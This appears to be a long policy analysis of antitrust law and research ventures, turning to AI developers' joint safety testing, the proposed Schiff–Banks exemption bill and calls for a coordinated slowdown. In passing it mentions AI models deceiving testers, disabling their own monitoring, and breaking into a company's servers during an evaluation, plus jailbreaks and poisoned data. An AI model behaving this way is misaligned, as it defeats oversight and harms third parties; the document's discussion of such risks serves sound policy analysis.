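Joining a venture made no clear difference on average, even when competitors were present. The loss appears among companies that met many of their competitors across all the ventures they belonged to. Companies in this group, the top quarter, met 39 percent of their competitors on average. Their loss is the only estimate in the table that exceeds twice its standard error, so it is the least likely to be due to chance. The gain from vertical ventures is less certain than the study's reported 5 percent significance level suggests.

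Duso and colleagues also estimated that the loss begins once a company meets more than 18 percent of its competitors, and concluded that collusion was likely above that threshold, though the figure has only moderate statistical support. Of the 678 companies that had ever joined a horizontal venture, 198 exceeded that threshold, including 16 of 34 computer makers in 1991 and 6 of 32 oil refiners in 1999.

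It is puzzling that such small groups would gain from colluding. In the example above, the two members who collude without cutting costs earn less than before, because the three outsiders expand. A cartel of four of the five companies would only break even. Duso and colleagues cite models in which a partial cartel is profitable, especially if its members are large compared with their rivals. Colluding is also more profitable if the companies sell distinct products and compete on price. A group with a fifth of the companies in an industry would need some such advantage to profit from colluding.

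Companies in large horizontal networks might also lose market share for an innocent reason, which is that large groups are hard to manage and their research may be less productive. To rule this out, the study looked at companies with many partners who were not competitors, and found that they gained market share. This rules out the management explanation only if working with competitors is no harder than working with other companies. SEMATECH's experience with AT&T's secret manufacturing process suggests that it is harder.

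Members could also lose market share without colluding, because outsiders may share a venture's benefits. The test depends on a venture lowering only its members' costs, but SEMATECH paid for better machines that suppliers later sold to everyone, including outsiders that had paid no dues. Customers would still be better off if members lost market share to those outsiders.

Companies may also join ventures because they are losing market share, as American chip makers did in 1987. The study tries to correct for this by predicting membership from a company's earlier patents, size and research spending. But large, established computer makers were the most likely to have many patents and many partners, and they might have lost customers to newcomers in the 1990s anyway. The study's market shares also leave out many foreign and private rivals, because its database covers only listed companies.

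The two approaches give different impressions of the chip industry. Gugler and Siebert, whose work Duso and colleagues cite, found that research ventures raised members' market share in the American semiconductor industry by about half a percentage point. Sovinsky found her strongest signs of collusion among makers of memory chips and microprocessors. Both could be right if research gains outweighed some collusion, or if only a few ventures were used to collude.

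Taken together, the studies give little reason to suspect the average registered venture of collusion, but they give moderate evidence of a problem where many direct competitors work together in a concentrated industry.

### Companies that meet in many ventures

Looking at ventures one at a time understates how often competitors met. Snyder and Vonortas (2005), in *Multiproject contact in research joint ventures*, examined all the ventures registered under the act and found that groups of companies very often took part in several together. Chevron, Amoco, Exxon and Texaco each belonged to more than 70 ventures. In 1999 Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors across all its ventures, but never more than 5 in any one. In 1997 Texas Instruments met 22 of its 127 competitors, and at most 11 in any one venture.

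Repeated contact makes it easier to punish a company that breaks a price agreement, because its partners can exclude it from several projects at once. But the same threat can also improve honest research, because partners can refuse to have a company in the next project if it sends its weakest engineers to this one. Companies that have already settled how to share costs and patents will also find it easier to work together again. The pattern that Snyder and Vonortas found therefore gives companies an opportunity to collude, but it isn't evidence that they did.

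The evidence suggests that agencies should look at all of a company's ventures together. Under their 2000 guidelines, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission normally accepted a research venture if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. Two oil companies could share 70 ventures that each passed this test, and their staff could still meet every week. Sovinsky proposes adding a rule of thumb based on the members' share of their product market, like the one agencies use for mergers. Duso and colleagues recommend examining the actual effects of large networks of competitors.

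The members' contracts are another source of evidence. In 2002 Majewski and Williamson examined the contracts of companies that had registered, and Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* used the act's filings to study how consortia arrange their research. A contract can show whether partners gave up their own research or had to license later inventions to each other, as the car makers did. But such clauses can be innocent, and companies that fix prices don't put that in a contract they may have to show a court, so the contracts alone can't establish whether the partners colluded.

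### What a public register can and cannot show

These studies were possible because companies that wanted the limit on damages had to publish their names. Without access to private records, researchers could match the names and dates in the Federal Register to company accounts and patents, then compare members with other companies over many years.

The register has large gaps, however. Companies report new members but usually do not report that a venture has ended. Sovinsky had to assume that each venture ended in the year its last new member joined, which gave her 386 ventures lasting three years on average. She found that other assumptions did not change her results. Small companies are also less likely to register, since they have less reason to expect an antitrust suit.

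A more serious gap is that companies formed 400 or more joint ventures of all kinds each year in the mid-1980s, and most never registered. Filing adds only the limit on damages, although Sovinsky describes the rule of reason as something companies obtain by filing. That limit is worth little to companies that plan to fix prices. They might avoid the register to escape attention, or join it to make their meetings look respectable, and in either case registered ventures may differ from the rest. Some of the companies that Duso and colleagues count as outsiders may also have belonged to unregistered ventures, which would make the comparison less clear.

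The register also does not record what participants said. The most revealing evidence about the car makers' pollution program was in letters and committee minutes that a grand jury had collected. A notice in the Federal Register would have accurately described that program as joint research on exhaust controls.

The market share test would also have missed an agreement to delay a device. Nearly every American manufacturer was a member, so there were hardly any outsiders to take their customers. If all the members had delayed the device together, their market shares could have stayed the same. Sovinsky and Duso both looked for collusion over sales, but an agreement to slow research can do harm without changing prices or market shares.

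Finally, the studies compare companies inside and outside registered ventures, or the same companies before and after 1993, but not the same ventures with and without the 1984 act. Any members that colluded might also have done so in a venture formed under the older law, as the car makers allegedly did. The evidence therefore helps us judge the danger of joint research between competitors, but not how much antitrust relief added to that danger.

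## Joint AI safety testing under current antitrust law

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to cooperate on safety under existing antitrust law, much as chip makers formed consortia two years before the 1984 act. The law gives them considerable room to test models together, but much less to decide together which models to release.

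### What the developers already do together

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot exercise in which each tested the other's models for alignment, or whether they behave as their developer intends. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that they tested only models that were already public. The exercise revealed few secrets because anyone can use a public model. But testing a model after its release is too late to keep a dangerous one from reaching customers.

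Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that American technology companies launched in July 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the forum announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement between members, but it has published very little about how the sharing works. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, quotes a May 2026 forum brief on what developers might share. One main category is exploitable flaws, such as poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

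On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The talks followed a July proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an American standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow development.

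Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body of their own by early 2027, without government oversight. According to 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. The organizers had not decided whether it would test models itself.

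Six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards under a White House accord of September 29, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. In November ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google or Meta, joined a declaration promising to allow some independent testing and develop common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Neither document changes antitrust law, and President Trump's signature on the accord would not protect the companies from a suit over what they agree to at their meetings.

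It is less clear whether any AI testing body has registered under the 1984 act. Felstead presents the act as something developers could use and names no testing body that has used it, but he does not report searching the Federal Register.

### A test in four steps

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, want to know whether their next models could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. They first share 200 hacking tasks and a method of scoring them. Then they tell each other how their unreleased models perform. Next they agree that a model passes if it completes no more than 10 of the tasks with its safeguards switched on. Finally, each promises not to release a model until it passes.

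| What the developers do | Does the 1984 act cover it? | Test a court would use | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Yes | Rule of reason | Very little |
| Share results on unreleased models | Yes, apart from commercial details the testing does not require | Rule of reason | What the results reveal about rivals' plans |
| Agree on a pass mark | Partly | Probably the rule of reason | Whether the mark shuts out rivals or limits effort |
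| Agree not to release until models pass | No | Per se rule or rule of reason | Which rule applies, and whether safety counts |

### Sharing methods and results

Sharing the 200 tasks easily fits the 1984 act's definition of joint research, so a court would apply the rule of reason. The developers could also limit any damages they owed by notifying the government.

Joint testing also seems unlikely to harm anyone, because each developer still decides what to build, what to charge and when to release it. The American car makers did the same when their panels compared laboratory measurements.

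A plaintiff could point out that the act does not protect companies whose sole purpose is to prepare a product for the market. That objection is weak against a test meant for many generations of models, but stronger against a final check of one model the week before its launch. A requirement that each developer give the others every safety technique it later invents would probably fall outside the act, like the car makers' license on future patents.

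Test results on unreleased AI models also fit the definition. An unreleased model is a prototype in the ordinary sense of the word, even though Congress was thinking of physical models and prototypes when it included their testing in 1984.

Sharing the results creates legal risk because a hacking score measures how dangerous a model is but also gives some indication of how well it programs, which customers pay for. Suppose the current models of all three developers complete about 40 tasks without safeguards. If A reports that its next model completes 120, B and C learn that A may be about to take a large lead, and they may hurry. If A reports 45, they learn that they can relax. The car makers gave each other similar reassurance in 1968, when they presented their 1970 emission controls to one another.

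The act's exclusion of commercial information does not mention test scores. It probably covers a planned launch date or price, since a tester seldom needs to know either. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site where law firms publish, discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment carry more antitrust risk than reports of particular vulnerabilities.

The developers could reduce this risk by sending their models to an independent tester. The tester would give each developer its own score and warn all three about any new kind of failure, without saying whose model had failed or when it was due for release. The pump manufacturers whose venture the Justice Department cleared in 1985 took similar precautions.

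Such precautions make the results somewhat less useful. If A finds an input that defeats a safeguard all three use, B and C need the exact input to fix their own models, but they don't need A's overall score. Under the rule of reason, a court would probably uphold an exchange limited to such details.

### Agreeing on a pass mark

Determining which test score indicates real danger is research, but agreeing on a common threshold is closer to writing a product standard, and the National Cooperative Research Act does not protect agreements about marketing a product. Developers have a fair claim to the act's protection if they only publish the threshold as a benchmark that each may use or ignore. Their claim is weaker if they must apply the threshold to their own products.

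Even outside the act, a court would probably use the rule of reason, because competitors often write safety standards together for good reasons. It would ask whether the mark keeps out smaller companies. If testing costs $20 million per model, each test would take 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for a start-up with $100 million. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the planned standards body could become such a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-source models.

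A pass mark can also discourage developers from making their models safer than it requires. Suppose A could get its model down to completing 2 hacking tasks, while B and C could get theirs down only to 10. Once all three accept 10 as safe, A has less reason to spend money on reaching 2. The German car makers did something similar when they agreed on tank sizes for exhaust fluid although they knew how to make cleaner diesels. Publishing each model's score would help, because A could then advertise that its model is safer.

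Moving the decision into a standards organization would provide only limited protection. The 2004 extension protects the organization but not the companies that vote on the standard, and three developers choosing a number in private would not meet its conditions.

### Agreeing not to release

The promise not to release a model that fails testing restricts what each developer sells, so it falls outside the 1984 act. The act would still protect the developers' testing. But a bank that lost money because the promise delayed a cheaper model could sue them for treble damages, even if they had registered the testing venture.

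Lawyers disagree mainly about which rule a court would apply. The law firm Holland & Knight writes that an agreement to slow development could count as an output restriction, and that a safety justification is unlikely to save the agreement if a court considers it a naked restraint, meaning one with no purpose except to limit competition. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* that it ordinarily condemns price fixing and output limits as illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

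The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason in that case, because college sports teams cannot offer games without agreeing on some restrictions. Developers could argue that their promise is also part of a useful joint project, but this is harder for them to argue because they can test models together and then decide separately whether to release them.

The rule of reason might not help them much either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead takes the decision to mean that courts are unlikely to accept claims that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular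 industry.

The developers' lawyers could try to distinguish the case. The engineers had banned price competition, whereas the developers would still compete on price and would compete to pass the test first. A safer model is also a better product, and customers usually can't check its safety themselves. On this view, the promise improves what the market offers, and the rule of reason does recognize that kind of benefit.

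But if customers want safe models, A can advertise that its model passed without stopping C from selling one that failed. The promise is needed mostly because a customer may not care whether C's model can attack a hospital unconnected to either of them. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because so much of the risk falls on people outside the transaction. It might, but protecting outsiders is harder to describe as a benefit to competition, and a judge who follows *Professional Engineers* could say that such protection is up to Congress.

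How the developers design the arrangement also affects the risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test pauses work on it and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. Felstead compares several versions of it:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust concern, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements.
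- If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. One developer's failure can still keep another's product off the market, however.
- If all of them sign a formal agreement to pause, they risk the per se rule.

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but they would also prove there was an agreement. A court might view a promise not to release models that fail a specific test more favorably because it is narrower than a general pause, but there is no precedent on either. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust specialists whether an agreed slowdown for safety should count as ordinary cooperation or needs special protection.

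Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by making the test mandatory. Felstead points out that if a statute prohibited the release of models that failed, developers that obeyed it would plainly not be conspiring.

### Guidelines and business review letters

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, partly because the guidelines did not address technologies such as artificial intelligence. The agencies offered no replacement, so AI developers had less guidance than before. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Commission, voted against the withdrawal.

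The two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked them to include a safe harbor for work on AI safety and security. It would not cover, among other things, agreements on price or output, or exchanges of sensitive information that the work does not need. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

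The old guidelines might not have helped the largest developers much. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had tested models together, they would have met the agencies' usual test for research ventures only if their lawyers could identify three other organizations able to do comparable safety research. Meta and xAI are plausible candidates, and Chinese developers might count as well, but a lawyer could not be certain that three would qualify. A safe harbor for safety testing could avoid this problem by depending on what developers share instead of how many rivals they have.

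New guidelines would not bind courts or private plaintiffs either, though Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive.

Companies that want an answer about a specific project can request a business review letter from the Justice Department. The Department relaunched this program on July 8, 2026, with an "open invitation" to companies. On August 5 it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, see the two events as a sign of both the value and the limits of such letters.

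The withdrawal of the 1987 letter is a poor reason not to ask for a new one. That letter lasted 39 years, much longer than a program for testing today's models is likely to run. Private suits are a bigger worry. A lawyer threatened to sue MCC's shareholders a month after the Justice Department gave its favorable answer.

A letter from the Department would be most useful for sharing results on unreleased models, because the antitrust risk depends largely on precautions that the developers can describe in their request. They would have to explain the project in some detail, and Felstead considers requesting a letter more onerous than relying on general guidance. If the developers asked about a promise not to release a model, the Department could well refuse to give a favorable answer, and they would have drawn its attention to the plan.

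### The rules on cyber threats

Developers have firmer assurance when they share information about cyberattacks. In April 2014 the two agencies said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical information, such as the internet addresses attackers use and the signatures that identify their software. The agencies left it in force when they withdrew the broader guidelines in 2024.

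Suppose criminals use a thousand false accounts to jailbreak A's model and have it write malicious software. If A sends B the addresses behind the accounts, the 2014 statement clearly applies. The text of the jailbreak resembles an attack signature, so the statement probably covers that too. But if A discovers that its unreleased model deceives its testers, there has been no attack, and the statement is little help. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that the agencies should update the statement because it does not adequately cover the flaws on the Frontier Model Forum's list.

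In 2015 Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted companies' exchange of cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes from the antitrust laws. Unlike the 2014 statement, the exemption also protects companies from private antitrust suits. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers some research shared between AI developers, but considers this too uncertain to rely on. The exemption would be easiest to apply to a jailbreak that attackers are using, and hard to apply to most tests of how an unreleased model behaves.

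The exemption has also become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing it for short periods. The law was originally due to expire on September 30, 2025, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. It lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026), and by late November 2026 it had lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Congress had by then set the expiry date at December 11, 2026, in a temporary funding bill that September.

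The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the law through 2035, and on November 1 thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision. The Senate had not begun debating its own version. Until Congress agrees on a long extension, developers can't safely plan a multi-year testing program around the exemption. If the law lapsed, they would have to rely on the 2014 statement and the rule of reason, unless Congress later restored the protection retroactively.

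### Does fear of antitrust law deter joint testing?

Developers have said that antitrust law makes them hesitate. In June 2023 Anthropic asked the federal government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows, to "mitigate legal uncertainty and advance shared goals". Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter cooperation, even if the developers would win. The agencies also acknowledged in their 2000 guidelines that the perception that antitrust laws are hostile might discourage useful projects.

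Fear of antitrust liability does not seem to have stopped developers from cooperating. The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement three months after the agencies withdrew those guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models the same year. In 2026 Anthropic gave companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft early access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The Competitive Enterprise Institute cites a warning that this coalition might violate the Sherman Act, but Anthropic went ahead with it.

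Unclear antitrust law may still have deterred the developers from doing more. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their exercise to public models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. That is a guess, and there are other good explanations. An unreleased model is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and an embarrassing result could help a rival. Secrecy also led AT&T to refuse to let SEMATECH share the details of AT&T's chip-making process, even though SEMATECH had registered under the 1984 act.

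If developers avoid sharing for such reasons, they can use antitrust law as a respectable excuse, saying that they would like to test each other's new models but their lawyers won't allow it. Several current and former antitrust officials think existing law already permits legitimate safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for it than the debate over a waiver suggests. Lehane's statement that OpenAI needs no waiver for its talks is consistent with this view, though he had an interest in making the talks sound lawful.

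Fear of a private suit is reasonable in principle, since neither the agencies' goodwill nor a business review letter would prevent one. But a plaintiff must show that the agreement injured it, and a company that merely sells a competing model would struggle to show that it lost money because A and B had compared hacking tests. Companies have much more reason to fear a suit over an agreement on releases, which directly affects what customers can buy. The broad exemption that AI companies sought from Congress and regulators was for a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

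Nobody has publicly identified a project that companies abandoned on legal advice, just as nobody did in the hearings before the 1984 act, though there may have been some. Antitrust law has probably made developers more careful about what they share without stopping them from testing together. But it is a serious obstacle to a joint promise about releases.

Developers could provide better evidence of whether antitrust law is what prevents joint testing. They can register a testing venture by filing a short notice, and the Justice Department is again inviting requests for business review letters. If developers registered, received a favorable letter and still did not share their unreleased models with each other, antitrust law would be a poor explanation for their reluctance.

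## The 2026 requests for AI antitrust relief

AI developers can test models together at modest legal risk, but agreeing to hold a model back could expose them to treble damages. In July 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to exempt some cooperation on AI risks from antitrust law, including agreements to delay a model. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss slowing down.

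### What the bill would protect

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill as S. 5105 on July 23. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, led the House version, H.R. 9914. It had nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to the American Institute of Physics' legislation tracker page *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

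Under the Senate text of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, companies could give each other information or assistance related to certain AI risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce those risks. Limiting testing can reduce risk because some tests are themselves dangerous. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation.

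The bill covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security, public health or safety.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
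- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
- AI is open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Joint safety testing fits this list well, and the bill names "evaluating" and "testing" among its permitted purposes. Developers that tested whether their models could break into a hospital's computers could share scores for unreleased models. If they notified the Justice Department, they could also agree not to release a model until it passed the tests. But the bill would not normally cover joint tests for racial bias, bad medical advice or harm to children who talk to chatbots. Developers would still rely on the 1984 act and the rule of reason for those tests.

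### What companies would have to prove

If sued, a company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill lets only an insubstantial part of the conduct serve other purposes.

A company that warns a rival about a flaw could prove this fairly easily, but companies that agree to a delay would find it harder. Suppose three developers postpone their next models for six months because a test shows that the models can disable their own monitoring. The delay also saves each developer $2 billion and lets the slowest one catch up. A customer who sued would search the developers' emails for evidence that executives welcomed those benefits. The developers would not know in advance how a court would decide, and if they could not show that money was an insubstantial motive, they would lose the exemption and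 might owe treble damages.

A company that receives information would have to use it for security purposes and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If it learned how well another company's unreleased model could hack and passed the score to its sales staff, it could lose its antitrust protection.

The bill does not allow companies that share information or assistance to fix prices, divide markets, monopolize, organize boycotts or exchange prices and costs. These exclusions do not cover agreements on delays, although the sponsors describe them as applying to the whole bill. The drafters may have had a good reason for this limit, since a delay itself restricts output and a court could read a broader exclusion as cancelling the exemption for delays.

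The gap is most worrying for boycotts. Suppose the three developers and the largest cloud companies agreed not to rent computing power to any start-up that failed the developers' safety test. They could call this a limit on AI development that reduces a covered risk, and the bill's exclusion of boycotts would not clearly apply. They would still have to prove their exclusive purpose, which would be hard if the start-up competed with them.

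Before companies delayed or limited a model together, they would have to tell the head of the Antitrust Division in writing what risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. They would not need the Division's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no limit on how long they could delay a model. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, implies that companies must give notice before any coordinated action, but the bill does not require notice for sharing information.

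The Justice Department would have to keep these notices secret and could use them only to seek an injunction. Customers and smaller rivals might therefore never learn that an agreement existed. Economists also could not study the agreements the way they studied the ventures in the public register under the 1984 act.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their defense. He could also stop a delay that companies had agreed on in good faith, if he showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. An administration that disliked slowdowns could argue, for example, that an American delay would let a Chinese company release a dangerous model first.

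### The bill and the 1984 act compared

The bill offers stronger protection than the 1984 act, but companies would find it harder to be sure they had it.

| | Schiff–Banks bill | 1984 act |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Sharing information and assistance on six kinds of AI risk; agreements to delay or limit AI | Joint research, including testing, in any field; no agreements on marketing or release |
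| Protection | No antitrust violation | Rule of reason; actual instead of treble damages after notice |
| Burden of proof | Companies must prove good faith and exclusive purpose | Plaintiff must prove unreasonable harm to competition |
| Notice | Only for delays and limits, before they start; secret | Optional, within 90 days of signing; public |
| Limits on using information | Security purposes only, with internal controls | No general limit, but no protection for exchanging prices or costs without a research need |
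| Injunctions | Available if the defense fails; the Attorney General can also stop conduct that raises overall risk | Available to the government and private plaintiffs |
| Legal fees | No special rule | Plaintiff pays for a baseless suit |
| Expiry date | None | None |

Nothing in the bill would stop companies from using both laws. In the earlier example, where a rival loses $40 million and its case takes five years, developers in a registered testing venture would owe nothing if they proved the bill's defense and about $59 million if they failed. For an agreement to delay a model, which the 1984 act does not cover, they would owe about $123 million if the defense failed. The bill would therefore make joint testing somewhat safer. It would reduce the risk of agreements to delay much more, but they would remain risky.

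Much of the bill's structure comes from the cyber-sharing law of 2015, but unlike that law, the bill has no expiry date. A permanent exemption would let developers plan testing over several years, but Congress would never have to check whether companies had misused it.

### How the sponsors argue from China

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage. Its main example is distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Developers can legitimately distill their own models, but the sponsors object to Chinese companies using false accounts to copy American models.

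Schiff's summary cites a campaign that Anthropic detected, in which Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. If the same laboratories also used false accounts at OpenAI and Google, the three companies could recognize the campaign sooner by comparing network addresses and patterns of questions.

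A copied model can also be more dangerous than the original. American companies run their strongest models on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and block it. Schnabel and Crane explain in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that Chinese companies often release the copies for anyone to download. Users can then cheaply remove any safeguards the copies have.

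Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between closed and downloadable models fell from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Better Chinese research could also have narrowed both gaps, and neither figure measures how much of the narrowing was due to copying.

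China is much more prominent in the sponsors' arguments than in the bill. Of the six risks, only the first is wholly about hostile countries, and the last is partly about them. The other four are dangers that could come from an American model with American users, and joint safety testing is meant to detect these. Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions that companies could agree to delay or limit their models.

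Ten days before introducing the bill, the sponsors submitted an earlier version as an amendment (Congressional Record, 2026). The amendment listed theft by hostile countries fifth among the risks, and its provision on delays protected only the exchange of information and assistance to coordinate them. The bill gave China more prominence by listing foreign theft first and naming distillation in that item. It also extended the protection to agreements to slow down.

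Similarly, in 1984 members of Congress cited competition with Japan to justify antitrust relief, but they gave the same protection to cement makers that had no foreign rival.

### The defense bill

Schiff and Banks had meant their amendment for the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so members often attach proposals that might not pass alone. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", which sets it aside, without rejecting it, until a senator calls it up.

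On September 17, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. That phrase and the headline's "sought" suggest that they had since lost it. The full Senate could not have voted for the exemption, because it had not begun debating its bill by early November. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a version that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed. Negotiators probably made any agreement on the exemption privately.

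In early December negotiators were close to releasing the final text. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills restricting China's access to AI chips and chip-making equipment, including Banks's AI Overwatch Act. Eastland does not mention the antitrust exemption, but her article is about chips, so the omission is only weak evidence that negotiators had left the exemption out. No one has publicly reported that it is in the final text.

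If the exemption is not in the defense bill and Congress does not pass it separately, S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers in November and that Whitesides co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members.

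### Amodei's narrow waiver

Amodei's request was separate from the bill. In September he called on the industry to deliberately slow AI development, warning that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

A waiver that covered only conversations would not be enough for a joint slowdown. Suppose three chief executives discuss a six-month delay, and each company then postpones its next model by six months. A plaintiff would claim that the companies had agreed to the delay, and the waiver might not protect them. A waiver from the antitrust agencies also would not stop private suits.

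According to Koenig, the broad antitrust exemption AI companies sought for a coordinated slowdown would solve the problem, but it would permit far more than talking.

The Schiff–Banks bill would protect the agreement as well as the talks, but only if the companies were addressing one of the six risks. It would not cover a slowdown meant to give workers time to find new jobs, but it might cover a slowdown in the use of AI to build better AI if the companies could show that this work created a substantial risk, such as losing control of a model.

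### The case for relief

Schnabel and Crane make the most detailed argument for the bill. They proposed a similar law in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on this one. They argue that AI researchers often need to cooperate faster than lawyers can review their plans. A researcher who finds a flaw on Friday may want to call a colleague at another company that afternoon, but lawyers cannot approve the call without studying the facts. Business review letters often take months. Legal review burdens small companies even more.

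Schnabel and Crane also think registration under the 1984 act will generally not help, because formal contracts do not suit such fast-moving work. This objection is overstated. The rule of reason applies to joint research whether or not companies register it, and companies could sign one general agreement and register that. The Frontier Model Forum's members already have an agreement to share information. The objection is stronger for agreements to delay, which registration cannot protect.

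Meserole's testimony is the most specific evidence that antitrust law has discouraged cooperation. He said antitrust concerns had made the forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. In 1984 Justice Department officials could not name an abandoned venture. Meserole did not name one either, but he identified a discussion that companies had avoided. He speaks for companies that would benefit from relief, and his example is about copying, not safety testing.

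His distinction between identifying and countering the copying makes legal sense. Companies that only share the addresses of false accounts still decide individually which customers to serve, but if they agree to cut off the same customers, a plaintiff could call it a boycott. A court would probably sympathize with companies that cut off fraudulent accounts, but an honest customer they blocked by mistake might sue.

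Schnabel and Crane give another example that bears more directly on safety testing. An executive order asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. Suppose company A wants to allow 90 days, but B and C will allow only 30. A would reach the market 60 days later than it had to, so it might agree to 90 days only if the others did too. The bill would protect that agreement if the companies made it to reduce a covered risk. Congress could also require 90 days from everyone, which would make the agreement unnecessary.

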